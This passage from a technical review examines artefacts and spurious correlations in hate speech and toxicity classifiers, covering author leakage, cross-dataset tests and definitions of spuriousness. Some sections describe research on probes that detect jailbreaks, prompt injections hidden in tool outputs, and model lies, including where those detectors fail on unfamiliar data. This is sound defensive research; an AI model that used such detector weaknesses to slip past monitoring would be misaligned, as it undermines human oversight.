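This test does not detect artefacts that all the datasets share. If toxic comments were shorter in every dataset, a classifier that relied on length would do well on each dataset left out. Leaving out a dataset also reduces the training data, which can lower scores for reasons unrelated to artefacts. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of hate speech datasets in 14 languages, controls for the amount of training data by drawing about 4,500 hateful texts and the same number of non-hateful texts from each sufficiently large dataset.

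### Recognising authors instead of abuse

A few accounts wrote most of the racist and sexist tweets in the Waseem dataset. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) examines two classifiers that had scored 93% and 94% F1 on this dataset, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar. It reproduces both scores, then finds that both teams had accidentally let test tweets into the training process.

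Badjatiya and colleagues learned their word vectors from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar included every hateful tweet three times to balance the labels, but did this before splitting the data into training and test sets. With 15% of the data set aside for testing, Arango and colleagues calculate that about 38% of the hateful tweets would have copies in both sets. Among hateful tweets in the test set, the share with a copy in the training data is much higher, about 98% (1 − 0.15²), because a tweet lacks one only if both of its other copies also went to the test set. A program that only looked for duplicates could therefore have found almost all the hateful test tweets.

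The table shows F1 averaged over the labels. The first two rows use three labels (racist, sexist and neither), and the last two use only hateful and harmless.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test tweets kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Test tweets by new authors only | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tweets from another dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |

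Correcting the mistakes lowered the scores by 15 to 20 points, but the corrected classifiers could still benefit from recognising authors. Two accounts wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program would score 87% F1 if it recognised only those two accounts, gave each account's tweets their usual label, and labelled all other tweets harmless. When they divided the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the two classifiers found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

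That test probably also changed the mix of hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in training, and the two prolific accounts each wrote more than 15% of the hateful tweets, so both had to stay in the training set. The hateful test tweets therefore came from minor contributors and were probably mostly sexist, since one of the two accounts wrote almost all the racist ones. The new authors may also have written about different subjects. The collapse in scores shows that the original scores were a poor guide to performance on other people's tweets, but it doesn't measure how much the original scores depended on recognising authors.

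Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by keeping at most 250 tweets per account under each label and adding the hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset to bring in more authors. On the SemEval tweets, which concern immigrants and women, F1 for the hateful label rose from about 21% to 53% for one classifier and to 62% for the other. They take this as evidence that spreading the training data more evenly across authors helps classifiers generalise.

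The error rates are less encouraging. For the Badjatiya classifier, recall rose from about 13% to 64%, but the false positive rate rose from 4% to 58%. For the Agrawal classifier, recall rose from about 13% to 87%, and the false positive rate from 6.5% to 67.5%. The difference between recall and the false positive rate grew from 7 to 20 points for the Agrawal classifier and shrank slightly for the Badjatiya classifier. Since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would score 59% F1 on the hateful label. The repair also introduced a new artefact, because every tweet taken from the Davidson dataset was hateful.

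### Recent tests of hate speech classifiers

In recent work, classifiers still perform much worse on datasets they were not trained on. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained two classifiers on one dataset at a time and tested them unchanged on others. The classifiers were DistilBERT, a small language model, and logistic regression on words and short strings of characters. The training datasets were Dynamic, which annotators wrote to fool classifiers; MHS, comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter; and HateXplain, posts from Twitter and Gab. HateCheck served only for testing.

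The classifiers' F1, averaged over the two labels, fell by up to 54 points when they were tested on another dataset. Duplicates are unlikely to have inflated the scores on the datasets they were trained on, because Paschalides and colleagues kept near-identical texts, and edited versions of the same text, on the same side of the train-test split. In the Dynamic dataset, this required removing 14.7% of the training texts.

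They also tested general language models that they had not trained on any of the datasets. Given each dataset's definition of hate speech, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.6% on HateCheck, 89.7% on Dynamic, 77.6% on HateXplain and 68.2% on MHS. Its scores varied by 29 points even without this training, though it may have seen these public texts before. Some labels are evidently harder to reproduce than others, so a 54-point loss should not be attributed entirely to artefacts in the training data.

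Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, compared four ready-made detectors on four datasets. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Test dataset | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | 75.4% | 79.4% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| HateXplain | 63.5% | 72.4% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Davidson | 73.6% | 82.3% | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| MHS | 71.8% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 55.5% |

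Detoxify came last on three datasets and first on the fourth, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, came first on two and last on MHS. A publisher could easily choose the wrong detector by comparing scores on only one dataset. Other teams trained these detectors, so a high score may also mean that a detector had been trained on similar texts.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that unbalanced training data cause the unevenness. They had eight language models write texts about 34 identity groups, in the voices of many characters. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a balanced selection of these texts raised its average F1 on the four datasets from 70.7% to 78.4%. They used several models partly to reduce dependence on one model's style. They had warned that classifiers trained on HateBenchSet, which is also machine-written, could learn patterns specific to the models that wrote it. They asked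 for two or three sentences whether the character viewed the group positively or negatively, which should also limit differences in length between the labels.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, reports a more detailed leave-one-dataset-out study on a related task, detecting malicious prompts. These include requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (attempts to persuade a language model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model processes for someone else). Because it is a workshop paper, its figures warrant more caution than those of a paper that has passed full conference review.

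Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. His main classifier was a probe, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. He merged two closely related datasets, held out each of the resulting 17 in turn, and repeated the comparison on three other language models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap |
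|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9.) With the Llama probe, a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when the dataset was left out of training. The error became about 22 times as common, which is easy to miss in an 8.4-point difference in AUC.

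The losses varied greatly between datasets. Six came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on those with its accuracy when he left the whole dataset out of training. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on Jayavibhav, a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard. Results also depended on the language model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

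Part of the gap in AUC may come from the way Fomin combined the scores. He pooled predictions from 17 classifiers, each trained without a different dataset, so a malicious prompt scored by one classifier is ranked against a harmless prompt scored by another. If the classifiers' scores are scaled differently, the pooled AUC falls even when each classifier ranks its own test set well. This is a real possibility, because the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

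### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier could gain by recognising the source. Based on Fomin's published counts, a program given only the name of a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time if it always chose that dataset's more common label. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, its AUC would be 0.974, higher than the Llama probe's 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training.

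Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This proves that information about the source was available to the probe, but not that the probe used it. Some of that information is also legitimate, since an archive of company emails and a collection of attempts to extract a password differ in substance as well as style.

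Datasets whose examples all have the same label are also awkward to test on. AUC can't be computed without both labels, and accuracy is just recall if every example is positive, or one minus the false positive rate if every example is negative. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% accuracy on AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests.

Fomin therefore separately checked the mixed datasets, which contain both labels. Excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the gap between cross-validation and leaving the dataset out of training averaged 12.5 points across the other five. He concludes that single-label datasets do not explain the gap. This is true when they are used as test sets, but the probes still trained on all 11 of them and may have learned from them to judge a prompt by its source. He would have to repeat the experiment with only mixed datasets to rule that out.

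### Which features depend on a single dataset

Fomin looked for the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a language model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of them active for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. He trained a classifier on these features, first with all the datasets and then with each one left out, and compared the weights. The retention of feature j is

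rⱼ = the minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.8 without one of them and 0.1 without another. Its retention is at most 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, so nearly all its weight depends on a single dataset. A negative value means that the feature changed sides when a dataset went missing.

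Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Most of Llama's 14 shortcuts depended on datasets that contain only attacks. Six of them were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good evidence in a simple comparison of the two labels.

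Low retention is a reason to examine a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is an artefact. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

When Fomin removed the 14 features, AUC changed by only 0.1 point. He calls this the pooled AUC in the discussion but describes it in the appendix as an average over the datasets with both labels. He infers that other features carry the same information and replace the removed ones. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap, and his experiment does not support that claim.

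### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin then tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. He tested six on Llama-3.1-8B and the seventh on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change with the dataset left out |
|---|---|
| Training against an opponent that guesses the source | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 points |
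| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 point |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing the two labels within each dataset | 0.0 points |
| Setting the 22 suspect features to zero | +0.7 points |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted directly from a gap in AUC, but none is large. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively. The first, domain-adversarial training, raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on the password attacks by 9, and he found no settings that both helped overall and gave stable results.

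Fomin's most informative failed attempt was deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. Recall rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks hidden in emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The 16 chosen directions also contained 9.2% of the probe's weight, measured by length, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin interprets this as a partial overlap between the information that identifies a dataset and the information that identifies an attack.

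Some overlap was inevitable in this collection because 11 of the 17 datasets have a single label. A direction that separates an all-malicious dataset from an all-harmless one also separates the labels. A method that uses only these data cannot determine which differences between the two datasets make a prompt malicious. Harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks would provide some of the missing evidence.

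### One pool of harmless prompts

A later study from the same company, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), used 13 benchmarks. Nine contain malicious prompts, but only four of those also contain harmless ones, which are needed to calculate an AUC. The study compared the malicious prompts in each of the nine with one shared pool of harmless prompts. This gives an AUC for all nine and makes the AUCs easier to compare, because the harmless prompts are always the same.

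A short instruction added after the user's message can help a probe recognise attacks from a dataset it was not trained on. One version tells the language model to begin its answer by classing the input as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the model's activations at the end of that instruction. Compared with no instruction, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUC was already near the maximum.

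An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of either, did about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. So almost all of the gain in ranking came from asking for a classification rather than from mentioning malice. David and Fomin kept the instructions similar in length, and an irrelevant remark about the ocean made almost no difference on Llama, so extra text alone can't explain the gain there. On Gemma, however, the remark added 1.3 points.

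David and Fomin describe their benchmarks as confound-controlled but sensibly do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. All nine benchmarks share one pool of harmless prompts, so a probe that learned a stylistic habit common to that pool would do better on all of them. The study shows that a probe's ranking on unfamiliar datasets can improve, but it does not show which features the probe uses. David and Fomin also do not claim to have closed the gap that the earlier paper measured.

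### When the system prompt gives away the label

Sometimes the label depends on how the experimenters produced the text, and they can break that link directly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 true and false answers from three language models to test probes meant to detect lies. For the true answers, the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) described a helpful assistant. For the false ones, it described a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The system prompt alone therefore predicted the label perfectly, much as the format of a question had revealed its purpose in Devbunova's experiment.

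To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and false answers under the same character's system prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested then failed. In three further tests, they made truth conflict with another feature, such as obedience to instructions. In one example, the instructions asked for square brackets, but the right answer to a sum was in round brackets and the wrong answer was in square ones. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. Such tests show the cause of a failure more clearly than testing on another dataset does, but only for features that researchers have thought to test.

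### Three causes of the same drop

A lower score on another dataset can come from artefacts, a different definition of abuse or new kinds of content. In the invented example, a larger share of long toxic comments alone lowered the classifier's recall from 78% to 62%.

A different definition of toxicity could produce nearly the same result. Suppose that a quarter of the comments labelled toxic in the new dataset are mild insults that the first team's annotators would have called harmless, and that the classifier flags 10% of these and 78% of the rest. Its recall is then 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 10%, or 61%. New content could also produce a recall of 61%, if a quarter of the toxic comments used coded expressions that were absent from the training data and the classifier flagged 10% of those and 78% of the rest.

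Abuse datasets often define abuse differently. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that the Waseem guidelines count the use of a sexist or racist slur as hate, while Davidson separates hate speech from offensive language. Waseem also covers only racism and sexism, so it treats other kinds of hate as harmless. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, call the resulting datasets incompatible. They add that an earlier study questioned 10% to 15% of the labels in Davidson and in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, and wrong labels lower a classifier's score whichever dataset it was trained on.

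Studies can define hateful posts differently even when they use the same dataset. HateXplain labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Paschalides and colleagues counted the offensive posts as not hateful, which made 31% of their test posts hateful. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counted them as hateful, which gives 59%. A classifier that flagged every offensive post would therefore be penalised for it in the first study but not in the second.

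Paschalides and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of definitions by giving models the same texts with and without the dataset's own definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. Agreement with the annotators improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and worsened significantly in another 29%. Stating the definition is therefore not a dependable way to correct for differences between datasets' definitions, perhaps because annotators don't apply definitions as written.

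Fomin tested a probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of openly harmful requests. When he left one out of the training data and kept the other, the probe caught 71.1% of the requests on average. When he left out both, it caught 44.6%. The probe may have done worse because it had not trained on the subject matter of such requests or on their direct style, and the score doesn't show which. Leaving out one dataset can therefore be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. Fomin also found overlap among the harmless prompts, some of which appeared word for word in more than one dataset.

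Developers need more than a score to separate the causes. In the invented example, scoring the new dataset by length bucket would reveal the change in length, because recall within each bucket would stay the same. Relabelling a sample under the original definition would expose the mild insults, and reading the missed comments would reveal the coded expressions. For the same reason, Wiegand and colleagues' hand check of new tweets about sport is much stronger evidence of an artefact than the drops in their cross-dataset scores.

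## When a predictive feature counts as spurious

Whether a classifier may use text length depends partly on what "spurious" means, and researchers use the word in several ways. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) found four meanings in a sample of research publications. Of the publications, 44% treated a correlation as spurious if it would not generalise to new data, 36% if it was irrelevant to the task, 28% if it was harmful and 18% if a person would not use it. Some gave more than one reason. Text length could be spurious under one definition but not another, since a link between short comments and abuse might hold on every platform and still be an unfair reason to remove someone's comment.

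### No single feature should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and does not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task with two labels a competency problem if

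p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every feature xᵢ, so that only combinations of features reveal the label. The 0.5 assumes that the labels are equally common. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that the definition also works if it only requires features and labels to be independent, which allows the base rate to replace 0.5.

To find violations, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

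z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of texts with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature and label were unrelated. In the invented dataset of 10,000 comments, 17.5% of the 4,000 short comments are toxic, against 10% of all comments, so

z = (0.175 − 0.10)/√(0.10 × 0.90/4,000) = 15.8

Chance alone would produce a z above 2.33 only 1% of the time. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, so they needed a stricter threshold of about 5. The z for text length is well above both thresholds.

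The test measures how strong the evidence for a correlation is, not how strong the correlation is, so the result depends heavily on the amount of data. With 40 short comments, 7 of them toxic, z would be only 1.6. With about 20,000 short comments, z would pass 2.33 even if only 10.5% of them were toxic, a difference of no practical importance.

Gardner and colleagues also describe how a collector's bias could produce such a correlation. The collector draws texts from an unbiased source. When a text has the feature but the "wrong" label, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. If the labels are balanced in the source, the favoured label's share among texts with the feature rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). By the same reasoning, if 10% of the source's comments are toxic, a collector who rejected 48% of the harmless short comments would raise the toxic share among short comments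 to 17.5%. Collecting more data in the same way would not lower that share.

Even mild correlations seem to affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. On average, the model gave a label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 words with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

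For a moderation tool, the main weakness of this definition is that it counts "idiot" as spurious along with text length, because people can quote the word or use it in jest. Gardner and colleagues concede that "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They object to relying on it when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language, which is not a publisher's goal in using a toxicity classifier.

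### Changing the feature but not the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what should happen when the feature changes. If Z is something that should not affect the prediction, and X(z) is the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, a classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

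For length, this means an insult should get the same score with or without a paragraph of neutral padding. Ordinary datasets do not contain both versions of a comment, so Veitch and colleagues work out what pattern an invariant classifier's scores must show in such data. They find that the pattern depends on how the data came about.

| Origin of the label and of its link with length | What an invariant classifier must satisfy | Check by length bucket |
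|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | Scores are independent of length among texts with the same label | Equal recall and equal false positive rates |
| The text shapes the label, and selective collection created the link | Scores are independent of length among texts with the same label | Equal recall and equal false positive rates |
| The text shapes the label, and a common cause created the link | Scores are independent of length overall | Equal shares of comments flagged |

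The middle row also requires that length add no information about the label once the rest of the text is known. Fairness researchers call the condition in the top two rows equalized odds and the one in the bottom row demographic parity. Comparing recall and false positive rates across length buckets therefore checks for equalized odds, but only at one threshold, while the full condition covers the whole distribution of scores.

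The classifier in the invented example fails both conditions. Its recall is 90% on short comments and 50% on long ones, and it flags 24% of all short comments but only 3.5% of long ones. Ravuru and Srivastava use a significance test that suits the comparison of false positive rates. They check whether the classifier predicts the wrong label more often when a cue points to it than when the cue is absent. For false alarms on 330 of 3,300 non-toxic short comments and 57 of 5,700 non-toxic long ones, z is about 20. They use the test only to choose which cues to examine further with rewritten texts.

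A classifier usually cannot meet both conditions, so the choice between them matters. A classifier that made no mistakes would flag 17.5% of the short comments and 5% of the long ones, which would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity.

For toxicity, the choice depends on what the label means. Annotators read a comment and then label it, which suggests that the text shapes the label. But the writer may have set out to insult someone, in which case the hostility that the label records came before the text. Eisenstein calls the question "somewhat vexed". If selective collection created the link with length, comparing recall and false positive rates is appropriate on either view.

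A common cause of length and toxicity is harder to deal with. A heated topic, for example, might make comments both shorter and more abusive. If the text shapes the label, then according to the table, the classifier should flag equal shares of short and long comments. But Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text unaffected by length is also statistically unrelated to it. A heated topic would break that assumption by putting more insults into short comments, and a classifier could then equalise the shares only by missing some insults or raising more false alarms. They acknowledge that their method discards more information than necessary in such cases.

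Their experiments show that choosing the wrong condition can leave a model more sensitive to irrelevant features. They altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews so that the spelling was related to the star rating, then trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. Reviewers write to explain a rating they have already chosen, so equalized odds was the right condition. At best, changing the spelling altered 1.4% of predictions with the equalized odds penalty and 2.8% with the other. In a test where the label was the product category and the irrelevant feature was the reviewer's sentiment, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

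A classifier can meet the right condition without being invariant. If padding made it miss 50 toxic comments it had flagged before and flag 50 it had missed, its recall would not change, although 100 decisions had. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives the same conditions from weaker assumptions and calls them one of the only testable consequences of invariance. Equal results across length buckets are therefore reassuring but cannot replace a padding test.

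### Informative features that are safe to ignore

Eisenstein uses a toy example to show that a feature can meet either Gardner's or Veitch's definition without meeting the other. His sentences have a subject, a verb phrase and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". Reviewers in the example tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" therefore predicts the label, but it is safe to ignore because replacing it with "sushi" would not change whether the sentence is positive.

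The opposite can happen with negation. If "was great", "wasn't great", "was awful" and "wasn't awful" are equally common, half of the sentences with each word are positive, so no word predicts the label by itself. Yet changing any of them reverses the meaning. Such a balance is very unlikely in real text, so almost every word will be somewhat informative. Eisenstein concludes that efforts to remove artefacts should concentrate on features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. Identifying these takes knowledge of the task, because the counts don't show whether changing a feature would change the label.

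Length is spurious in the invented dataset because it predicts toxicity, yet adding neutral text to an insult would rarely make it harmless. But a dataset can also hide a usable length cue. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 short comments and 1,000 long ones, with 100 toxic comments in each group.

| | Toxic among 100 comments with a slur | Toxic among 900 comments without one | Toxic overall |
|---|---|---|---|
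| Short | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Long | 40 | 60 | 10% |

Perhaps many of the long comments quote a slur to condemn it. An audit of length alone would find no problem, but a classifier could rely on the combination of length and the slur instead of learning to recognise condemnation.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to treating every undesirable correlation in the same way. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. The word "not" does not settle whether one sentence contradicts another, but often nobody could tell without it. They separate the two kinds of feature with two probabilities:

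- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if a text that has both the feature and the label lost the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in a text that has neither.

Irrelevant features score low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and a good classifier has to use it along with the rest of the sentence.

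Joshi and colleagues mention text length as a possible feature but do not classify it. Its classification depends on how the length changes. If neutral padding is added or removed, both probabilities are close to zero, so length is irrelevant. But length looks much more like "not" than like a director's name if longer comments contain more ordinary sentences, each sentence has a 1% chance of being an insult, and one insult makes the comment toxic. Under these assumptions, a one-sentence comment is toxic 1% of the time and a ten-sentence comment 9.6% of the time. Cutting a toxic ten-sentence comment to one randomly chosen sentence would make it harmless about 90% of the time, while adding nine sentences to a harmless one-sentence comment would make it toxic about 9% of the time.

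The distinction affects how to interpret a classifier's failure on comments of a different length. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels in a set of sentence pairs, trained RoBERTa on pairs with one value of a feature and tested it on pairs with the other. When the feature was a pair of exclamation marks, accuracy hardly varied. When the feature was the number of words the sentences shared, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs. They suggest that the two groups need different knowledge, such as synonyms in one and geography in the other. Short and long abuse may also differ in this way if one consists mostly of slurs and the other of insinuation. A classifier trained on short comments could then fail on long ones even if length never predicted the label in its training data.

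Tests built from counterexamples have a related problem, because they introduce new features as well as new labels. RoBERTa was tested on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but in which one sentence did not follow from the other. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from its usual dataset and 56.2% of those from HANS, a set written to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in the usual dataset, so the lower figure does not measure reliance on shared words alone.

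### The case for using length

As the calculation with ten sentences shows, a longer text is more likely to contain an insult, which is one reason to let a classifier use length. A classifier that recognised every insult would not need length, but real classifiers miss some, and length is evidence of whether they have missed one. If a classifier misses three insults in ten, a ten-sentence comment in which it finds none still has a 3% chance of containing one, compared with 0.3% for a single sentence.

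Short outbursts may also be more common among abusive messages, as Wang and Zhu expected. If people write less when they vent than when they argue, brevity is evidence of the writer's state of mind, much as a row of capital letters is. The Wikipedia data are consistent with this, although the way the comments were collected could have produced the same pattern.

A cue that still predicts toxicity where the classifier is used improves its accuracy there, as length did for the even-odds comments in the invented dataset. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier may leave out information useful in every setting. In one of their examples, enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model made to ignore the enthusiasm would also ignore the detail.

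On some definitions, a length cue is not spurious if it keeps helping prediction in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software that chooses between algorithms, calls a feature spurious if it adds information to the core features in training but adds none in deployment. Some other cues are accepted even though they are fallible. For example, Ramponi and Tonelli list "idiot" as a reasonable sign of hate, although it sometimes appears in friendly jokes. If accuracy in deployment is the standard, length differs from "idiot" only in being weaker evidence.

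### The case against

These arguments conflict over whether long or short comments are more suspect, since long comments have more room for insults but a tendency to vent makes short ones suspect too. Which effect is stronger can differ between platforms, and in the Weibo corpus the sexist comments were longer than the others. Adragna and colleagues warn that a feature can be stable across the training data without causing toxicity. On the even-odds comments, using length gives a gain of 17 percentage points over guessing if the developer is right about the direction of the pattern, and an equal loss if the developer is wrong.

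A platform can reduce this risk by labelling a random sample of its own comments and checking whether the pattern holds there. A company that supplies one classifier to many platforms would have to do this for each platform.

The relationship between length and toxicity can also change after deployment. A platform may raise its character limit, or abusive users may notice that long comments tend to get past the classifier. They can pad an insult in seconds without making it less hurtful, but removing the insulting words would defeat its purpose. Eisenstein argues more generally that frequencies in language shift between settings more readily than the meanings of words. The share of short comments that are abusive is therefore more likely to change than the meaning of "idiot", so the two cues differ in stability and not only in strength.

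The last objection applies even if the pattern never changes. A person who writes "No, read it again" has done nothing wrong, but a classifier that relies on length raises that comment's score because other people's short comments were abusive. A moderator defending a removal can cite an insult as the reason, but not a word count. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* also warns that such correlations can reduce trust when a classifier's decisions have to be explained.

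This objection is strongest when the classifier removes comments automatically. If its score only ranks comments for moderators, a platform that keeps checking that the pattern holds could reasonably use length, provided long abusive comments still reach the moderators.

### Why nobody can balance everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing the training data until no irrelevant feature predicts the label is neither achievable nor desirable. Their example has four training texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once under each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what the words mean, and it would then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good".

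Also balancing the pairs would prevent this, but it would remove the information a classifier needs to learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn, because every complete text would be equally likely to have either label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal. The number of combinations is also a practical obstacle. With five length buckets and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a developer would have to balance 5,000 combinations of one word and a length, and about 2.5 million of two words and a length.

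Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that readers need default assumptions. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless the context suggests otherwise, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn this. By that reasoning, a classifier might use length as a default when a comment's wording is unclear. But they would rather have a model abstain or ask for more information when unsure, which for moderation would mean passing the comment to a person. They also make an exception for social biases, where they want to discourage models from having a default. Judging a writer by what other writers of short comments have done is open to a similar complaint, although length is not a social group.

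The best reply to Schwartz and Stanovsky is that developers do not need to balance every feature. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise. Following Eisenstein, a developer can balance only the few features that predict the label but should not affect it. Length is a good candidate, since equalising the base rate across five length buckets takes five adjustments and removes no word from the vocabulary. This would remove the simplest reason for a classifier to rely on length, though the classifier could still use length in combination with particular words.

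*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal, 2023) proposes estimating how much a feature actually affects the label, then training the classifier to give it that much influence, rather than keeping or eliminating the whole correlation. In the invented dataset, short comments are 12.5 percentage points more likely to be toxic than long ones. If shortening the same comments made annotators call only one more in a hundred toxic, the classifier would be trained to give length an effect of about 1 point rather than 12.5 or zero. On toxicity data and film reviews, Bansal reports higher accuracy than ordinary training, both overall and on the texts that contradict the spurious correlation. The method depends on an accurate estimate, and the estimate for length depends on whether the comments were shortened by cutting neutral padding or sentences that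 might contain the insult.

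## Attempts to remove artefacts from data and models

A developer who finds an artefact can change the training data or how the model learns from them. Researchers have tried both on abuse data, mainly to stop classifiers from giving too much weight to particular words and dialects. They usually measure success by the false positive rate on harmless texts that contain the artefact. A classifier can lower that rate by learning to tell these texts from toxic ones, or by giving every text with the artefact a lower score. Lower scores can also make it miss more toxic texts, so recall matters as much as the false positive rate.

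### Filtering out easy examples

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several debiasing methods on the Founta tweets. They dropped the spam and merged hateful and abusive tweets into one toxic label, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. To measure bias towards particular words, they listed three kinds: inoffensive names for minority groups (such as "gay"), slurs and other possibly offensive names for those groups, and swear words unrelated to identity.

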